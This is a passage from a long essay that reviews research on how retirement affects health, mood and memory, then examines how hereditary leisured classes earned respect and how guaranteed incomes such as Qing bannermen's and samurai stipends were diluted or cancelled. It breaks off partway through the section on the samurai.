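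The largest of the recent studies, Sato and Noguchi's *Heterogeneous associations of retirement with health and behaviors* (2025), is fairly positive. It used surveys of 106,927 people aged 50 to 70 in 35 countries, with each country's pension age as the instrument for retirement. Retirement led both men and women to rate their health higher. Women also did better on a memory test, were more able to manage daily tasks alone, exercised more and smoked less. Men showed no such change in their habits. When Sato and Noguchi ignored pension ages and tracked people as they retired, retirement appeared to worsen health, which shows how much selection can distort the results. The estimates based on pension ages may be a little too favourable, because the people who dropped out of the surveys were in worse health.

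The improvement in mood may not last. Maddock, Simmons and colleagues (2026), in *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health*, followed 10,698 Europeans who retired during the study and asked them about twelve symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep and tearfulness. Retiring because they had reached the pension age lowered the count by about a quarter of a symptom. But over time, symptoms fell slightly for the first two years and then began to rise, especially among men. These changes were small, at less than a tenth of a symptom a year. Lottery winners, who mostly kept working, showed no clear change in mental health.

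*Retirement as risk or relief?* (Hansson, Berg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in Sweden every year as they moved from work into retirement. Between 2015 and 2023, the share who were fully retired rose from 22 to 78 percent, and average life satisfaction rose from 24.2 to 25.9 on a scale from 5 to 35. These are raw averages, and nearly half of the people had stopped answering by the end, so they don't show that retirement caused the increase. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that retirement makes most people miserable.

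### Memory and "use it or lose it"

A job makes people solve problems, remember things and talk to others. According to the "use it or lose it" hypothesis, mental abilities fade when people stop exercising them, so retirement should speed up cognitive decline, the loss of memory and reasoning with age. A related theory holds that demanding work builds up a "cognitive reserve", which helps the brain work around damage, so a lifetime of engineering should partly protect a retired engineer. The two theories differ on whom retirement should harm most, because under "use it or lose it" people with interesting jobs lose the most stimulation when they stop.

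Coe, Arp and White (2025), in *Retirement and Cognitive Function in Later Life*, reviewed 42 studies. Among those that compared people before and after retirement, 20 found that mental performance fell and six found no significant effect. Studies that better controlled for selection and for factors such as schooling were more likely to find no effect. Coe and colleagues conclude that the evidence leans towards "use it or lose it" but is "far from convincing".

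In one of the best-known studies, published in 2010, Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis used differences in pension ages between the United States and European countries, and found that retirement caused a large and immediate drop in memory. They allowed for age but not for education, and later researchers showed that leaving out education had greatly exaggerated the drop. Another team used differences in European pension ages, allowed for education and found no significant effect. Studies that followed the same people over time did find a decline. An American study found more harm to women, while an Australian one found more harm to men.

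The type of job people retire from seems to matter here too. One European study in the review found that each year of retirement lowered mental performance by 6 percent of a standard deviation, but that people leaving very physically demanding jobs improved at once by half a standard deviation. An American study found no significant effect on white-collar workers and a gain for blue-collar workers. Other studies found no benefit from leaving physical work, and Sato and Noguchi found no difference between types of job. Their test was weak, however, because they lacked information on how physical the job had been for more than half of their observations of retired people.

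### When the work disappears

Studies based on pension ages describe people who leave work when society expects them to. In *Does Employment Slow Cognitive Decline?*, Kouchekinia, Neumark and Bruckner (2026) looked instead at places where jobs became scarce, which makes their study more relevant to automation than most. They used national industry trends to predict local employment. For example, they expected employment to fall in an area with many car factories if the car industry shrank nationally. In American survey data from 1996 to 2018, men aged 51 to 64 lost mental sharpness faster in areas where employment was predicted to fall.

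The share of men with a job falls by 18 percentage points between the ages of 51 and 61. In a column about the study, *Increasing Employment in Pre-Retirement Years Slows Cognitive Decline* (2026), the researchers estimate that halving this fall would raise men's average cognitive score by a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to cancel out the average decline over those ten years.

This estimate is too large to be the effect of having a job alone. For nine extra men in work to raise the average score of a hundred men by a tenth of a standard deviation, each of the nine would have to gain more than one standard deviation, about eleven times the normal decline over the decade. A more plausible explanation is that losing an industry harms a place in several ways. Men who keep their jobs may lose income, sleep or friends, which would lower their scores too. In that case the study overstates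 how much having a job helps the mind, but it may be a fair guide to what happens to people when the jobs around them disappear.

The researchers can't tell which part of working protects people. Their method also couldn't test whether women respond the same way, because local slumps barely predicted whether women worked.

### Choice, and what replaces the job

Evidence beyond the mortality studies also suggests that choice matters. A review by Bassanini and Caroli, cited by Filomena and Picchio, found that being forced to retire and being forced to keep working do similar harm to health, while voluntary retirement is often good for mental health. Other reviews report that depression is most common among people who retired because of illness or a compulsory retirement age. Some of this is selection, since people forced out of work by illness would have a reason to be depressed even if they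 still had a job.

Most studies of retirement include few people who had no choice about when to stop working. Hansson and colleagues asked retirees whether they had chosen when to stop, and scored the answers from 0 for a completely free choice to 2 for no choice. The average score each year was between 0.28 and 0.41. An average effect in a group like this is weak evidence of how retirement affects people who had no choice.

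Being able to leave work gradually may help. From 2002, workers in Spain with at least 33 years of contributions could draw most of their pension while working as little as 15 percent of their usual hours, if their employer agreed. Among people with too few years of contributions to qualify, each extra year before leaving work raised the chance of dying in one's sixties by 4.4 percentage points. Among those with enough, an extra year made no clear difference. The gap between the two groups is probably not due to chance, though it could be. Fortune (2026) reported that David Neumark, who co-wrote the American study of local slumps, has also called for phased retirement and flexible hours. But a Japanese study in Coe and colleagues' review found that mental performance suffered among retirees who went part-time with their old employer, and not among those who stopped completely or found a part-time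 job elsewhere.

Maddock and colleagues found that retirement changed symptoms of depression about as much in people who lived alone as in people who didn't, although those who lived alone had more symptoms throughout. This doesn't settle whether retirement is hardest on people who lose their main source of company, because some widows who live alone have busy social lives and some husbands are lonely.

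Researchers know little about what retirees do instead of working, because surveys that test memory rarely record how people spend their days. Americans aged 65 to 74 watch nearly four hours of television on a weekday. The contrast between men and women may offer a clue. Retirement made women more active in the 35-country study and did them no measurable harm in Austria. Kuhn and his co-authors suggested in 2010 that Austrian women of that generation had more to do at home and had relied less on a job for their standing. If so, men suffered partly because they had nothing else to occupy them or earn them respect. Nobody has tested this directly in the Austrian data.

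### Stopping decades early

We can't learn much from pension rules about people who stop work in their thirties or forties, because eligibility ages are rarely that low. The nearest thing to a natural experiment in Coe and colleagues' review comes from Ireland, where a "marriage bar" required women to give up their jobs when they married. Many of them spent most of their adult lives outside paid work. Irene Mosca and Robert Wright used the removal of the bar to compare women who had been out of work for different lengths of time, and found that each additional year out of work was associated with a mild decline in mental performance.

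These women are an imperfect comparison with people living on unearned income, because the law had pushed them out of their jobs, many went on to raise children and run households, and they depended on a husband's wage. Their experience still suggests that small losses can add up over decades, so a result from the first two years of retirement may not hold for forty.

Accounts by people who saved enough to retire at 35 are anecdotal, and selection makes them hard to learn from. These people are unusually well paid or unusually frugal, and have often planned for years. Those who enjoy early retirement also have more reason to write about it than those who quietly went back to work. Their accounts can show that some people thrive without a job from an early age, but not how common that is or how someone who had never wanted to stop working would cope.

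Even people forced to retire at 60 have advantages that someone without work at 30 would lack. Their friends are retiring at about the same age, and other people think they have earned their rest. A retired bricklayer can still say he was a bricklayer. Someone no employer had ever needed would have the same free time but no past career, and the studies of retirement don't include anyone in that position.

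## How hereditary leisured classes spent their time and earned respect

Hereditary elites had no careers, but they rarely lacked respect. Some earned it by governing or studying, and others got it from birth and good manners. How they gained respect seems to have mattered a good deal for how they lived and whether outsiders thought they deserved their income.

### Aristotle, Veblen and Russell on leisure

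Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BC, believed that leisure made a good life possible. In the *Politics* he argued that the citizens of the best state must not be craftsmen, traders or farmers, because they needed leisure to develop their characters and take part in government. Slaves or foreign serfs would do the farming.

Aristotle thought people with free time needed something worth doing for its own sake, such as music or philosophy, and training to do it. He distinguished leisure from rest and amusement, and regarded amusement as a medicine for people worn out by work. He complained that the Spartans had trained only for war, and he compared military states in peacetime to unused iron, which loses its temper. He also thought that people living in abundance especially needed justice and self-control, because good fortune tends to make people insolent.

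Aristotle was open about the force behind this arrangement. He wanted the citizens to own the land and carry weapons, because "those who carry arms can always determine the fate of the constitution". He preferred farm slaves without much spirit, so that they wouldn't revolt. The people whose work supported the citizens' leisure had no share in the happiness that he thought the state existed to provide. Earlier in the *Politics*, he acknowledged that masters wouldn't need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

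The American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people get esteem only for wealth and power that others can see. Someone who visibly does nothing productive must be rich enough not to need to, so leisure became proof of rank and work a mark of inferiority. He called this conspicuous leisure. The leisured class could still be very busy with government, war, sport and religious observance, which were honourable because nobody took them up in order to produce anything.

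A gentleman spends much of his time out of sight, so he needs evidence of how he has spent it. According to Veblen, this is why leisured classes prized good manners, dead languages and correct spelling. Because these take years to learn and don't earn money, they show that a person has had years to spare. The theory also accounts for the ruined gentleman who would rather go hungry than take a job. But Veblen supported it mostly with anecdotes, including one about a French king who supposedly let a fire burn him because the servant whose job was to move his chair was away.

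If Veblen was right, leisure earns respect only while most people can't afford it. In a society where nobody had to work, not working would not distinguish anyone, so people who wanted to look superior would have to find another way.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *In Praise of Idleness* (1932), thought the leisured class was unjust but had been indispensable. It had "contributed nearly the whole of what we call civilization", he wrote, including the arts, the sciences and philosophy. But he thought it was an extremely wasteful way to get them, because for one Darwin there were tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought of anything cleverer than hunting foxes and punishing poachers. Russell wanted to give everybody leisure instead, by cutting the working day to four hours and educating people to use the rest. He guessed that at least one person in a hundred would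 then spend their free time on something of public importance.

Russell gave no evidence that the leisured class contributed "nearly the whole" of civilisation, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure its share. Mumford (2008), in *Russell's Defence of Idleness*, objects that Russell had no clear way to separate contributions to civilisation from ordinary work. On Russell's view, the architect of a public building makes a contribution but the mason who cuts the stone doesn't, even though the building couldn't be built without the mason's work.

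People also produced much of civilisation for money. Shakespeare, Russell's example of someone more valuable than a labourer, wrote plays for a commercial theatre company. Mumford points out that Russell's essay was itself paid work, one of hundreds of popular articles he wrote in the 1930s when he was short of money. A safer claim is that some people with private incomes did valuable things that nobody would have paid them to do.

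### Versailles and the salons

The court of Louis XIV at Versailles was full of people who didn't work for pay and saw no dignity in doing so. Collier thinks court life in this period came about as close as anything in history to running purely on relationships. Courtiers got ahead by winning favour, so they spent much of their time finding out who had it. Collier's main source is the duc de Saint-Simon, a courtier who wrote the most famous memoirs of the period.

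Saint-Simon devoted much of his life to precedence, the rules about which ranks took priority over others. He fought over which families could use a certain heraldic emblem and whether magistrates could wear a piece of ceremonial headgear in front of dukes. He despised the king for giving his illegitimate sons high ceremonial rank and for handing the government to talented commoners, which left dukes with little to defend besides ceremony.

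In *The Court Society*, the sociologist Norbert Elias explained why courtiers at Versailles kept up a routine that many of them found tedious. Getting the king dressed was a ceremony, and each small task, such as handing him his shirt, belonged to somebody of a particular rank. Anyone who gave up a ceremonial privilege lost status to whoever took it over, so nobody wanted to be the first to stop. The king used the ceremonies to reward some nobles and slight others, which helped him control a class that had taken up arms against the crown when he was a boy.

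Many courtiers also depended on the king for posts and pensions, so part of their obsession with his favour was concern for their income. People with an income guaranteed by law would have less reason to care what a king thought of them, which limits what Versailles can show about a society without work.

The hostesses and guests of the salons of eighteenth-century Paris were nearly all aristocrats, and they talked overwhelmingly about politics and one another. This is Collier's summary of research by the historian Antoine Lilti, who studied the writing they left behind. The salons are known as places where philosophers and aristocrats discussed the ideas of the Enlightenment, but the philosophers who attended were there more as entertainment. Letters may exaggerate the amount of gossip a little, since people are more likely to write to a friend about a scandal than about an argument over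 taste. Still, the salons suggest that leisure does not reliably produce Enlightenment conversation, even among the people best placed to have it.

### The English gentry

English landowners also lived on rents, but the Crown relied on them to run the countryside. It appointed them as unpaid justices of the peace, who tried minor offences, licensed alehouses, supervised poor relief and looked after bridges and prisons. Elected county councils did not take over most of the administrative work until 1889.

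The justices governed partly for their own benefit. From 1671 to 1831 the law let only substantial landowners and a few others hunt game, and the justice who sentenced a poacher might well own the pheasants that had been taken. Russell's joke about the country gentlemen is therefore partly fair, though punishing poachers was also part of governing a county. Many of the gentlemen the Crown appointed as justices never did any of the work.

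The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought that the English nobility differed from the French because it had kept its public duties. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), he argued that French nobles had once governed and protected the peasants who paid them dues. Royal officials gradually took over the governing, but the nobles kept the dues, their hunting rights and their exemption from the main direct tax. The peasants could no longer see what they were paying for. English aristocrats, by contrast, had accepted heavy taxes so that they could keep governing.

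Tocqueville's contrast between France and England is too simple. French nobles still led the army, and by the eighteenth century they paid some direct taxes. England also had a parliament that controlled taxation, and the two countries differed in many other ways that could explain why only France had a revolution in 1789. But his explanation is plausible, and it adds something that Aristotle and Veblen missed. People may tolerate a privileged class as long as they get something in return, and turn against it when they don't, even if its privileges haven't grown.

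Some landed families also produced scientists. Henry Cavendish, a grandson of two dukes, measured the density of the Earth at his own house. Lord Rayleigh, who helped discover argon, did much of his research in a laboratory on his family estate. Charles Darwin also did his research without ever needing a salary.

A list like this is a bad way to judge a class because it leaves out the landowners who had the same freedom and did nothing with it. To find out how often leisure led to science, one would need to know what share of the gentlemen who could have done serious research actually did it. Russell's "tens of thousands" is only a guess at how many could have.

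Darwin is an unusual example of the landed gentry, because his money came largely from his father's medical practice and investments and from the Wedgwood pottery business, and his father expected him to take up a profession. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son, and John Dalton, a weaver's son who taught for a living, did science of comparable importance without any private income. These examples show that an independent income can free someone who already has a passion for research to pursue it, but not that it often creates that passion.

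### American women on charity boards

For *Women of the Upper Class* (1984), the sociologist Susan Ostrander interviewed wealthy women in an unnamed Midwestern city. Their husbands had jobs, though some only managed the family's money. Only one of the women had a job. All the women served on the boards of prominent institutions such as the opera, the symphony and hospitals. Their work there was almost entirely fundraising, and they were well qualified for it because they knew the other rich people.

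Most of them enjoyed it, as Collier reports. Board work gave them more responsibility than they could have had in a paid profession without the qualifications, and it left them time for their families. About a third disliked it and did it anyway. All of them felt that they had to give something back to justify their position, but they cared surprisingly little about results. One told Ostrander, "It's that illusion of being useful that's satisfying." Another said that a lot of it was busy work. (They may have been too modest, since a hospital can use the money whatever its fundraisers think of their meetings.)

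The boards also helped keep the women's class in charge. Many of the women did not want the professional staff, or the people the charities served, to have much say in how things ran. Their social world was small, and they belonged to the same clubs. One woman who had married into one of the city's oldest families twenty years earlier still called herself an outsider.

Veblen's theory explains the exclusive clubs well, but the fundraising less well. A woman who only wanted to display her leisure didn't need to sit through meetings she disliked. More likely, these women wanted something that resembled work because they lived in a country that respected it. Tocqueville had noticed the same thing about rich Americans in the 1830s. They felt they owed it to public opinion to spend their leisure on business or public duties, and that a man who merely enjoyed himself would get a bad name.

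### Full-time religious study in Israel

Among ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews in Israel, a man can earn great respect by spending his adult life studying religious texts. Unmarried men study at a yeshiva and married men at a kollel. In *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, Cahaner and Malach (2025) report 169,366 such students in 2023, up 83 percent in ten years, in a community of about 1.45 million people. Unlike courtiers or women on opera boards, most of these scholars are far from rich, so wealth can't explain the respect they get.

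| | Ultra-Orthodox Jews | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25 to 66 with a job | 54% | About 87% |
| Families in poverty | 33% | 14% |
| Average household income a month, before tax | 14,816 shekels | 24,466 shekels |
| Adults who volunteer | 40% | 23% |
| Satisfied with their economic situation | About a quarter | About a quarter |

An ultra-Orthodox scholar's wife does much of the work that supports him. Eighty-one percent of ultra-Orthodox women have a job, nearly as high a share as among other Jewish women, and when a household has only one earner, it is almost always the woman. The state also pays for the men's studies, and relatives and community loan funds help in emergencies.

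The poverty gap is large, but ultra-Orthodox Jews are about as satisfied with their finances as other Jews are. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics has also found in its social surveys that they are more satisfied with their lives overall. This is only mildly encouraging about life without a paid job, because the surveys include the scholars' wives and the men who work, and faith, large families and close neighbours could each explain the result. The ultra-Orthodox figures also exclude people who were unhappy enough to leave the community.

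We also can't assume that all these men study because they prefer it to a job. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Workforce Participation of Haredi Yeshiva Students Under the Exemption Age* explains that, under the rules in force in 2022, yeshiva students could work without conditions related to military service only from the age of 26. A younger man who openly took a job risked losing his exemption, and some students probably worked off the books. By 26, many have few options other than study. Only 16 percent of ultra-Orthodox boys take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 86 percent of pupils in the state and state-religious schools.

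Employment among ultra-Orthodox men rose quickly until 2015 and has barely changed since. Cahaner and Malach think this is probably because the state increased its support for students. The Haredi Institute for Public Affairs partly blames attempts to draft ultra-Orthodox men who work, according to ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues*. In both explanations, men respond to incentives as well as to the prestige of study.

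The dispute over military service shows the conflict that can follow when a group values its contribution much more than outsiders do. Many ultra-Orthodox Jews believe that religious study protects the country. Other Israelis, who have done long stretches of reserve duty since the attack of 7 October 2023, mostly want them to serve. All Israel News reported that about 23.5 percent of Israelis eligible for military service are now ultra-Orthodox. Yet only 2,560 ultra-Orthodox men entered the army in 2024. Cahaner and Malach think even that figure is too high, because most of the recruits counted as ultra-Orthodox no longer see themselves that way.

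In July 2026 the Israeli parliament passed a law that froze arrests of ultra-Orthodox men who evaded the draft. The High Court suspended it less than a day later (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*). In September all nine judges on the panel struck it down, and eight of them also found it unconstitutional (Baruch, 2026, *Supreme Court unanimously strikes down law freezing arrests of haredi draft evaders*).

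Ultra-Orthodox Jews have kept most of their exemption through votes. Israeli prime ministers need coalition partners, and the two main ultra-Orthodox parties, Shas and United Torah Judaism, raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2 percent in 1992 to 14.1 percent in 2022. Shas fell to six of the 120 seats in the October 2026 election, but neither of the two big blocs won a majority. The outgoing coalition, which included the ultra-Orthodox parties, won 53 seats, the opposition 48 and the Arab parties 19 (Globes, *Count complete*, 2026).

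United Torah Judaism was soon bargaining with Gadi Eisenkot, an opposition leader trying to form a government. On 3 December their negotiators agreed on a framework for full-time students, although the party's rabbis would make the final decision, according to The Yeshiva World's *MAJOR COALITION BREAKTHROUGH*.

The ultra-Orthodox have a strong political voice but fairly little leverage. Their households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households, and the army has learned to manage with very few of their sons. Ultra-Orthodox parties get results because their voters are loyal and other politicians need their seats.

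### Whether people without work police one another

Collier uses several of these cases to argue that a world without work could be unpleasantly narrow. People can live meaningful lives without jobs, and through most of history they didn't see work as a source of dignity. But they need the respect of their peers, and a job lets them earn it from strangers through skill and effort, whoever their parents are. Collier expects that without jobs, people's standing would depend more on their family or group. Because each member's behaviour would reflect on the others, they would watch one another and care a great deal about who gets in.

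Collier's most useful case is a neighbourhood where people worked. The sociologist Herbert Gans lived among working-class Italian Americans in Boston's West End in 1957 and 1958. The men had jobs, mostly insecure ones, but took no pride in them. They spent their free time with a fixed circle of relatives and childhood friends, and their standing depended on loyalty to it. The circle was warm but very conformist, and boys who did too well at school or wanted office jobs were likely to be bullied. This was partly because people who wanted a different life had already moved to the suburbs. Still, the West End suggests that where people get respect matters more than whether they have jobs, and that having a job doesn't stop them from policing one another.

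Close ties don't automatically bring political influence. When the city decided to demolish the neighbourhood, the residents failed to organise against the demolition. They distrusted anyone who tried to lead, and they had no unions or clubs to build on. Ultra-Orthodox Israelis, by contrast, whose communities are at least as close, accept their rabbis' authority and have their own political parties.

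Collier also cites evidence of what Americans get from work. In the late 1930s, government-funded writers recorded the life stories of thousands of elderly people, and a 2025 analysis found that work featured in them as prominently as family and community. People valued doing a job well, their skills and the recognition of bosses and colleagues. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss heard much the same from workers who returned after the COVID-19 lockdowns, many of them greatly relieved.

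This is good evidence that jobs supply impersonal respect, but other things can supply it too. Amateur runners, bakers and chess players win the admiration of strangers for their skill, and most of them never earn anything from it. It doesn't seem to matter much if a machine is better. Computers have been able to beat the world's best chess players since the late 1990s, and people still admire grandmasters. A bus driver only has to be competent to know that his passengers rely on him, but it is much less certain that hobbies could supply respect to most of a population, including people with no special talent.

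There is also good reason to doubt that lack of work made courtiers and society women so exclusive, because they had inherited hierarchies much older than themselves. Collier accepts this about the courts, citing Elias, and says that our society would begin from "a much saner starting point". A class that holds its position by birth has to care who marries whom, whether or not its members have jobs. The effects of leisure and hereditary rank can't be separated in these cases, because the same people had both.

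Exempting everyone from work would also be different from exempting a few. Many of the rules at Versailles and on the charity boards served to keep a leisured minority apart from people who worked, and such rules would lose that purpose if nobody had to work. No peasants would have to pay for other people's idleness, although the owners of the machines might come to resent being taxed to support everyone else.

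Universal leisure would remove one motive for snobbery, but people would still have others. The West Enders were not an elite, yet they kept their distance from neighbours of other ethnic backgrounds whom they had lived beside all their lives. Ultra-Orthodox Jews set themselves apart by religious observance.

Much may depend on whether people need their relationships to survive. Adam Smith thought that people had once needed allies and kin to survive, but that in a commercial society they could support themselves and so were free to choose friends out of sympathy. Collier fears that a world without jobs would bring back a similar dependence, even if everyone had enough money, because people would rely on their group for their whole identity. That could happen, but the courtiers at Versailles also relied on other people for money, as do poor scholars' families in Israel. A regular income that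 no patron, relative or rabbi could take away would at least make it easier to leave a group that had become oppressive.

### What the better-functioning groups had in common

The English gentry, Ostrander's women and the Israeli scholars all seem to have had a better time than Saint-Simon. Money can't be the reason, because the scholars are often poor and Saint-Simon was a duke. Members of each of the three groups expected one another to carry out a regular duty. They learned it young, usually did it in company, and believed it served something beyond their own rank, though some of Ostrander's women had doubts. Saint-Simon also had plenty of training and company, but he put his energy mostly into defending rank itself.

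These duties also let people earn some respect through effort. A country gentleman could become known for handling county business well, and a poor man's son can become a respected scholar. Standing therefore depended a little less on birth or a king's moods. This fits Gabriel's finding that people without jobs do better if they find elsewhere what a job would have provided.

People can find a duty satisfying even if it doesn't impress outsiders. The scholars' studies earn them respect in their own community and a good deal of anger elsewhere. But outsiders' opinions matter more for the security of a group's income, if Tocqueville was right about the French nobles.

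This evidence is anecdotal. The cases are few, Collier and other writers picked them because they were striking, and nobody surveyed the gentry about their life satisfaction. The duties also existed because someone needed them done. The Crown had few officials in the English counties, and hospitals wanted rich people who could raise money from other rich people. If machines could do such work better, the duties would survive only where people insisted that a person do them. Government is the most obvious candidate, because many people can take turns at it. Aristotle wanted his citizens to govern this way, although they also had the power that came with holding the weapons and the land.

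## How guaranteed incomes shrank or were cancelled: bannermen, samurai and Spartans

The bannermen of Qing China and the samurai of Japan had weapons but, unlike Aristotle's ideal citizens, relied on the state for pay, which both groups eventually lost. Spartan citizens had land as well as weapons, yet most families dropped out of the citizen body within a few generations.

A hereditary income can be diluted as more people share the same sum, restricted by tighter rules on who qualifies, or cancelled by the payer. Dilution tends to lead to the other two, because it leaves the payer with a growing number of poor dependants who expect more money.

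### The arithmetic of dilution

Suppose a state sets aside 100,000 silver coins a year for 1,000 families, or 100 coins each. If the number of families grows by 1 percent a year, after a century about 2,700 families will get 37 coins each. In general, if a group grows at a yearly rate g, each member's share of a fixed fund after t years is 1/(1 + g)^t of the original. After a century, the share falls to 61 percent of the original with growth of 0.5 percent, and to 14 percent with growth of 2 percent. This happens even if the state keeps its promises, and the drop in any one year is too small to start a revolt.

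Inflation has a similar effect. If prices also rise by 1 percent a year, the 37 coins will buy only what 14 coins bought at the start.

The state could instead promise 100 coins to every family. That protects the families but makes the bill 2.7 times as large, which the state can afford only if its revenue grows too. Or it could do roughly what the Qing dynasty did, and keep the stipend at 100 coins but fix the number of stipends. After a century, the average would still be 37 coins per family, but 1,000 families would get the full amount and 1,700 would get nothing.

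### What the Qing paid its bannermen

The Manchus, a people from the northeast, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China until 1912. Their army, the Eight Banners, was also a hereditary caste. It enrolled soldiers together with their families, and it included Mongols and Han Chinese whose ancestors had joined the Manchus or surrendered to them. (The Han are China's ethnic majority.)

According to *Manchus and Han* (Rhoads, 2000), an ordinary cavalryman received 36 taels of silver (about 1.3 kilograms) and well over a tonne of grain a year. This was at least twice what the dynasty paid the Han soldiers in its other army. Bannermen also got grants for weddings and funerals, lighter punishments for crimes and a large share of government posts, and a soldier's widow kept half of his stipend. *Tributary Labour Relations in China During the Ming-Qing Transition* (Moll-Murata, 2016) gives an estimate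 that the banners took 21 to 25 percent of the state's budget around 1730, for about 2 percent of the population. Most of the money fed the soldiers' families and horses.

In return, the dynasty controlled how bannermen lived. They could fight, hold office or farm, but not trade or take up any other occupation, even if they had no soldier's post. A bannerman in Beijing needed permission to travel more than about 13 miles from the city. The emperors wanted a loyal military caste that was always available, so the law partly required the idleness that critics later despised.

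The number of paid soldiers stayed at around 300,000 while the banner population grew to perhaps six million. Rhoads estimates that by the late nineteenth century only about one man in ten had a soldier's post. In the Guan, a northeastern banner family, three of the 87 males in the generation living in the early 1800s were soldiers. Rhoads also cites a Chinese history that puts the share of men with posts at one in three around 1640 and one in eight a century later, though it offers little evidence for these figures. If the number of posts had stayed the same, these shares would mean that the banner population grew by about 0.9 percent a year, close to the rate in the example above.

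Rhoads's figure of one in ten may be too low for Beijing, because it comes from family records and village registers in the northeast. In three companies from the Beijing area in 1904, roughly half the adult men or more had a post. But a soldier's pay bought less than it used to. The novelist Lao She, whose father was a palace guard on three taels a month, recalled that whenever the stipend arrived, his family paid off its debts and had so little left that it had to buy on credit again. An earlier generation had sold nearly all of the family's land.

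### How the dynasty tried to cut the cost

Qing emperors wrote off bannermen's debts, bought back land they had mortgaged and created lower-paid posts for reservists. These measures helped for a while, but the banner population kept growing.

From 1754 the Qianlong emperor reduced the number of people who qualified. He discharged most of the Han bannermen in the provincial garrisons, turned them into ordinary civilians and gave their places to Manchus and Mongols from Beijing. Descendants of men captured in the dynasty's later wars were hit hardest. The emperor did not pick them because they were the worst soldiers. They had the lowest standing in the banners and the weakest ties to the dynasty, and he had other people who wanted their jobs. (Kuwait, whose citizens share in its oil money, has also narrowed the group that counts as citizens.)

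The dynasty also tried to replace stipends with land. Between 1742 and 1758, according to Chen's *State-Sponsored Inequality*, it moved 3,000 banner households from Beijing to Lalin, in Manchuria. Their families had lived in the capital for a century, and many soon abandoned the land and went back.

The Qing state tried again nearby in the early nineteenth century, with more preparation. Before the first 53 Beijing households reached Shuangcheng in 1824, it had sent 3,000 banner families from elsewhere in Manchuria to help them settle. It gave each Beijing household twice as much land as it gave those families. But only 698 households from Beijing and the nearby town of Rehe came over two decades. Beijing alone had about 76,000 banner households in the mid-nineteenth century, so the scheme moved less than 1 percent of them and can hardly have helped the budget.

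### How the stipends ended

The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war from 1851 to 1864, showed that the dynasty could no longer rely on the banners to defend it. New armies under Han commanders did much of the fighting that saved it. Afterwards the government, which was short of money, cut stipends by 30 to 40 percent and replaced the wedding and funeral grants with loans.

An edict of 1865 allowed bannermen to leave the system and earn their own living, but Rhoads found no evidence that many did. (Moll-Murata dates the end of the limits on their occupations to 1863, but in practice the limits continued.) In 1900 foreign armies invaded to put down the anti-foreign Boxer uprising and destroyed the banners' best-equipped units. The next year two senior officials, Zhang Zhidong and Liu Kunyi, proposed phasing out the system gradually. Bannermen could leave if they wished, and the state would not fill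 their places. It would spend the savings on schools to teach those who stayed a trade, and would stop each man's stipend only when he could support himself.

The plan was sensible and might have worked if the dynasty had adopted it a century earlier. But the empress dowager Cixi, who ran the government, did not act on it. Rhoads reports that the state, burdened with war costs and indemnities, cut stipends again instead. More and more bannermen ignored the ban on other work, and some soldiers in Beijing began pulling rickshaws.

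The Qing dynasty went on paying bannermen for decades after they had lost most of their military value. Moll-Murata calls the system uneconomic and says the emperors kept it for political reasons. They trusted people who shared their origins or whose ancestors had proved their loyalty. The emperors also belonged to the group themselves, so they could hardly abolish it.

The revolutionaries who overthrew the dynasty in 1911 and 1912 had no such attachment. Their writers complained that Manchus lived off the Han without farming or labouring, much as the French peasants Tocqueville described resented nobles who no longer governed them. But the new republic promised, in return for the emperor's abdication, to keep paying stipends until it had found the bannermen another livelihood.

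How long bannermen kept receiving stipends depended on where they lived. In cities where they had fought to the end, such as Xi'an and Nanjing, the stipends stopped at once. Where they had negotiated a surrender, they usually got a few more months of help. In Beijing, where Manchus were 20 to 25 percent of the population, payments continued until 1924, but by then they were almost worthless. In 1914 President Yuan Shikai put a clause in the constitution declaring the agreement permanent, but parliament left it out when drafting a new constitution two years later.

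Efforts to find bannermen other work mostly failed. In October 1912 officials in Jingzhou sent 1,500 of them down the Yangzi to resettle in Wuhan, with $30 each and no training. More followed, but most soon returned. In Guangzhou, by one rough estimate, a fifth of the Manchus lived comfortably, three-fifths got by as pedlars and labourers, and a fifth barely survived on odd jobs or begging.

### Whether the bannermen were really idle

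Much of the evidence for the traditional story, that free rice made a warrior people idle and weak, comes from outsiders who disliked what they saw. Alexander Hosie, a British consular official who visited Chengdu in the 1880s, described the bannermen there as lazy-looking parasites on government pay. Sidney Gamble, an American who surveyed Beijing in the late 1910s, thought that many Manchus would rather starve than work. Revolutionaries also had an obvious motive to portray the bannermen this way.

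According to Chen, historians have revised this picture over the past thirty years or so. As state support dwindled, many banner people became part of the society around them, and some became local landlords and leaders. In Manchuria, most lived in the countryside, where they farmed, fished and hunted, and depended much less on the stipend. A bannerman who strolled around Chengdu with a birdcage had the same hereditary status as one who farmed land in Shuangcheng, but he had few legal ways to earn a living.

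Long dependence may still have made some people less willing to work. The people Gamble described had for several years been free to take any job. But they had grown up without a trade, and most could get only badly paid, physically hard jobs. Many people used to some comfort would have been slow to accept such jobs, whatever their upbringing.

### The samurai and their bonds

Japan dealt with its hereditary warriors much faster. Samurai had once lived on their own land, but in the late sixteenth century their lords moved them into towns and paid them stipends. When the civil wars ended in the early seventeenth century, they became officials in heavily overstaffed local governments. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, explains that this left many lords permanently short of money. They couldn't tax farmers much more, because the farmers might flee to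 another lord's territory, and they couldn't cut stipends much without losing their samurai's loyalty. By 1871 more than three-quarters of these local governments owed more than a year's revenue.

In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, and began to govern in the name of Emperor Meiji. Three years later they abolished the local states, and the lords gave up their territories peacefully. The government gave the lords pensions and noble titles, and many were glad to get rid of their territories' debts.

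The government also took over the stipends, which went to about 400,000 households, or nearly 5 percent of the population. The stipends took up more than 30 percent of state spending, and the government wanted that money for industry and a modern army. In 1873 it introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a hereditary class to fight for it.

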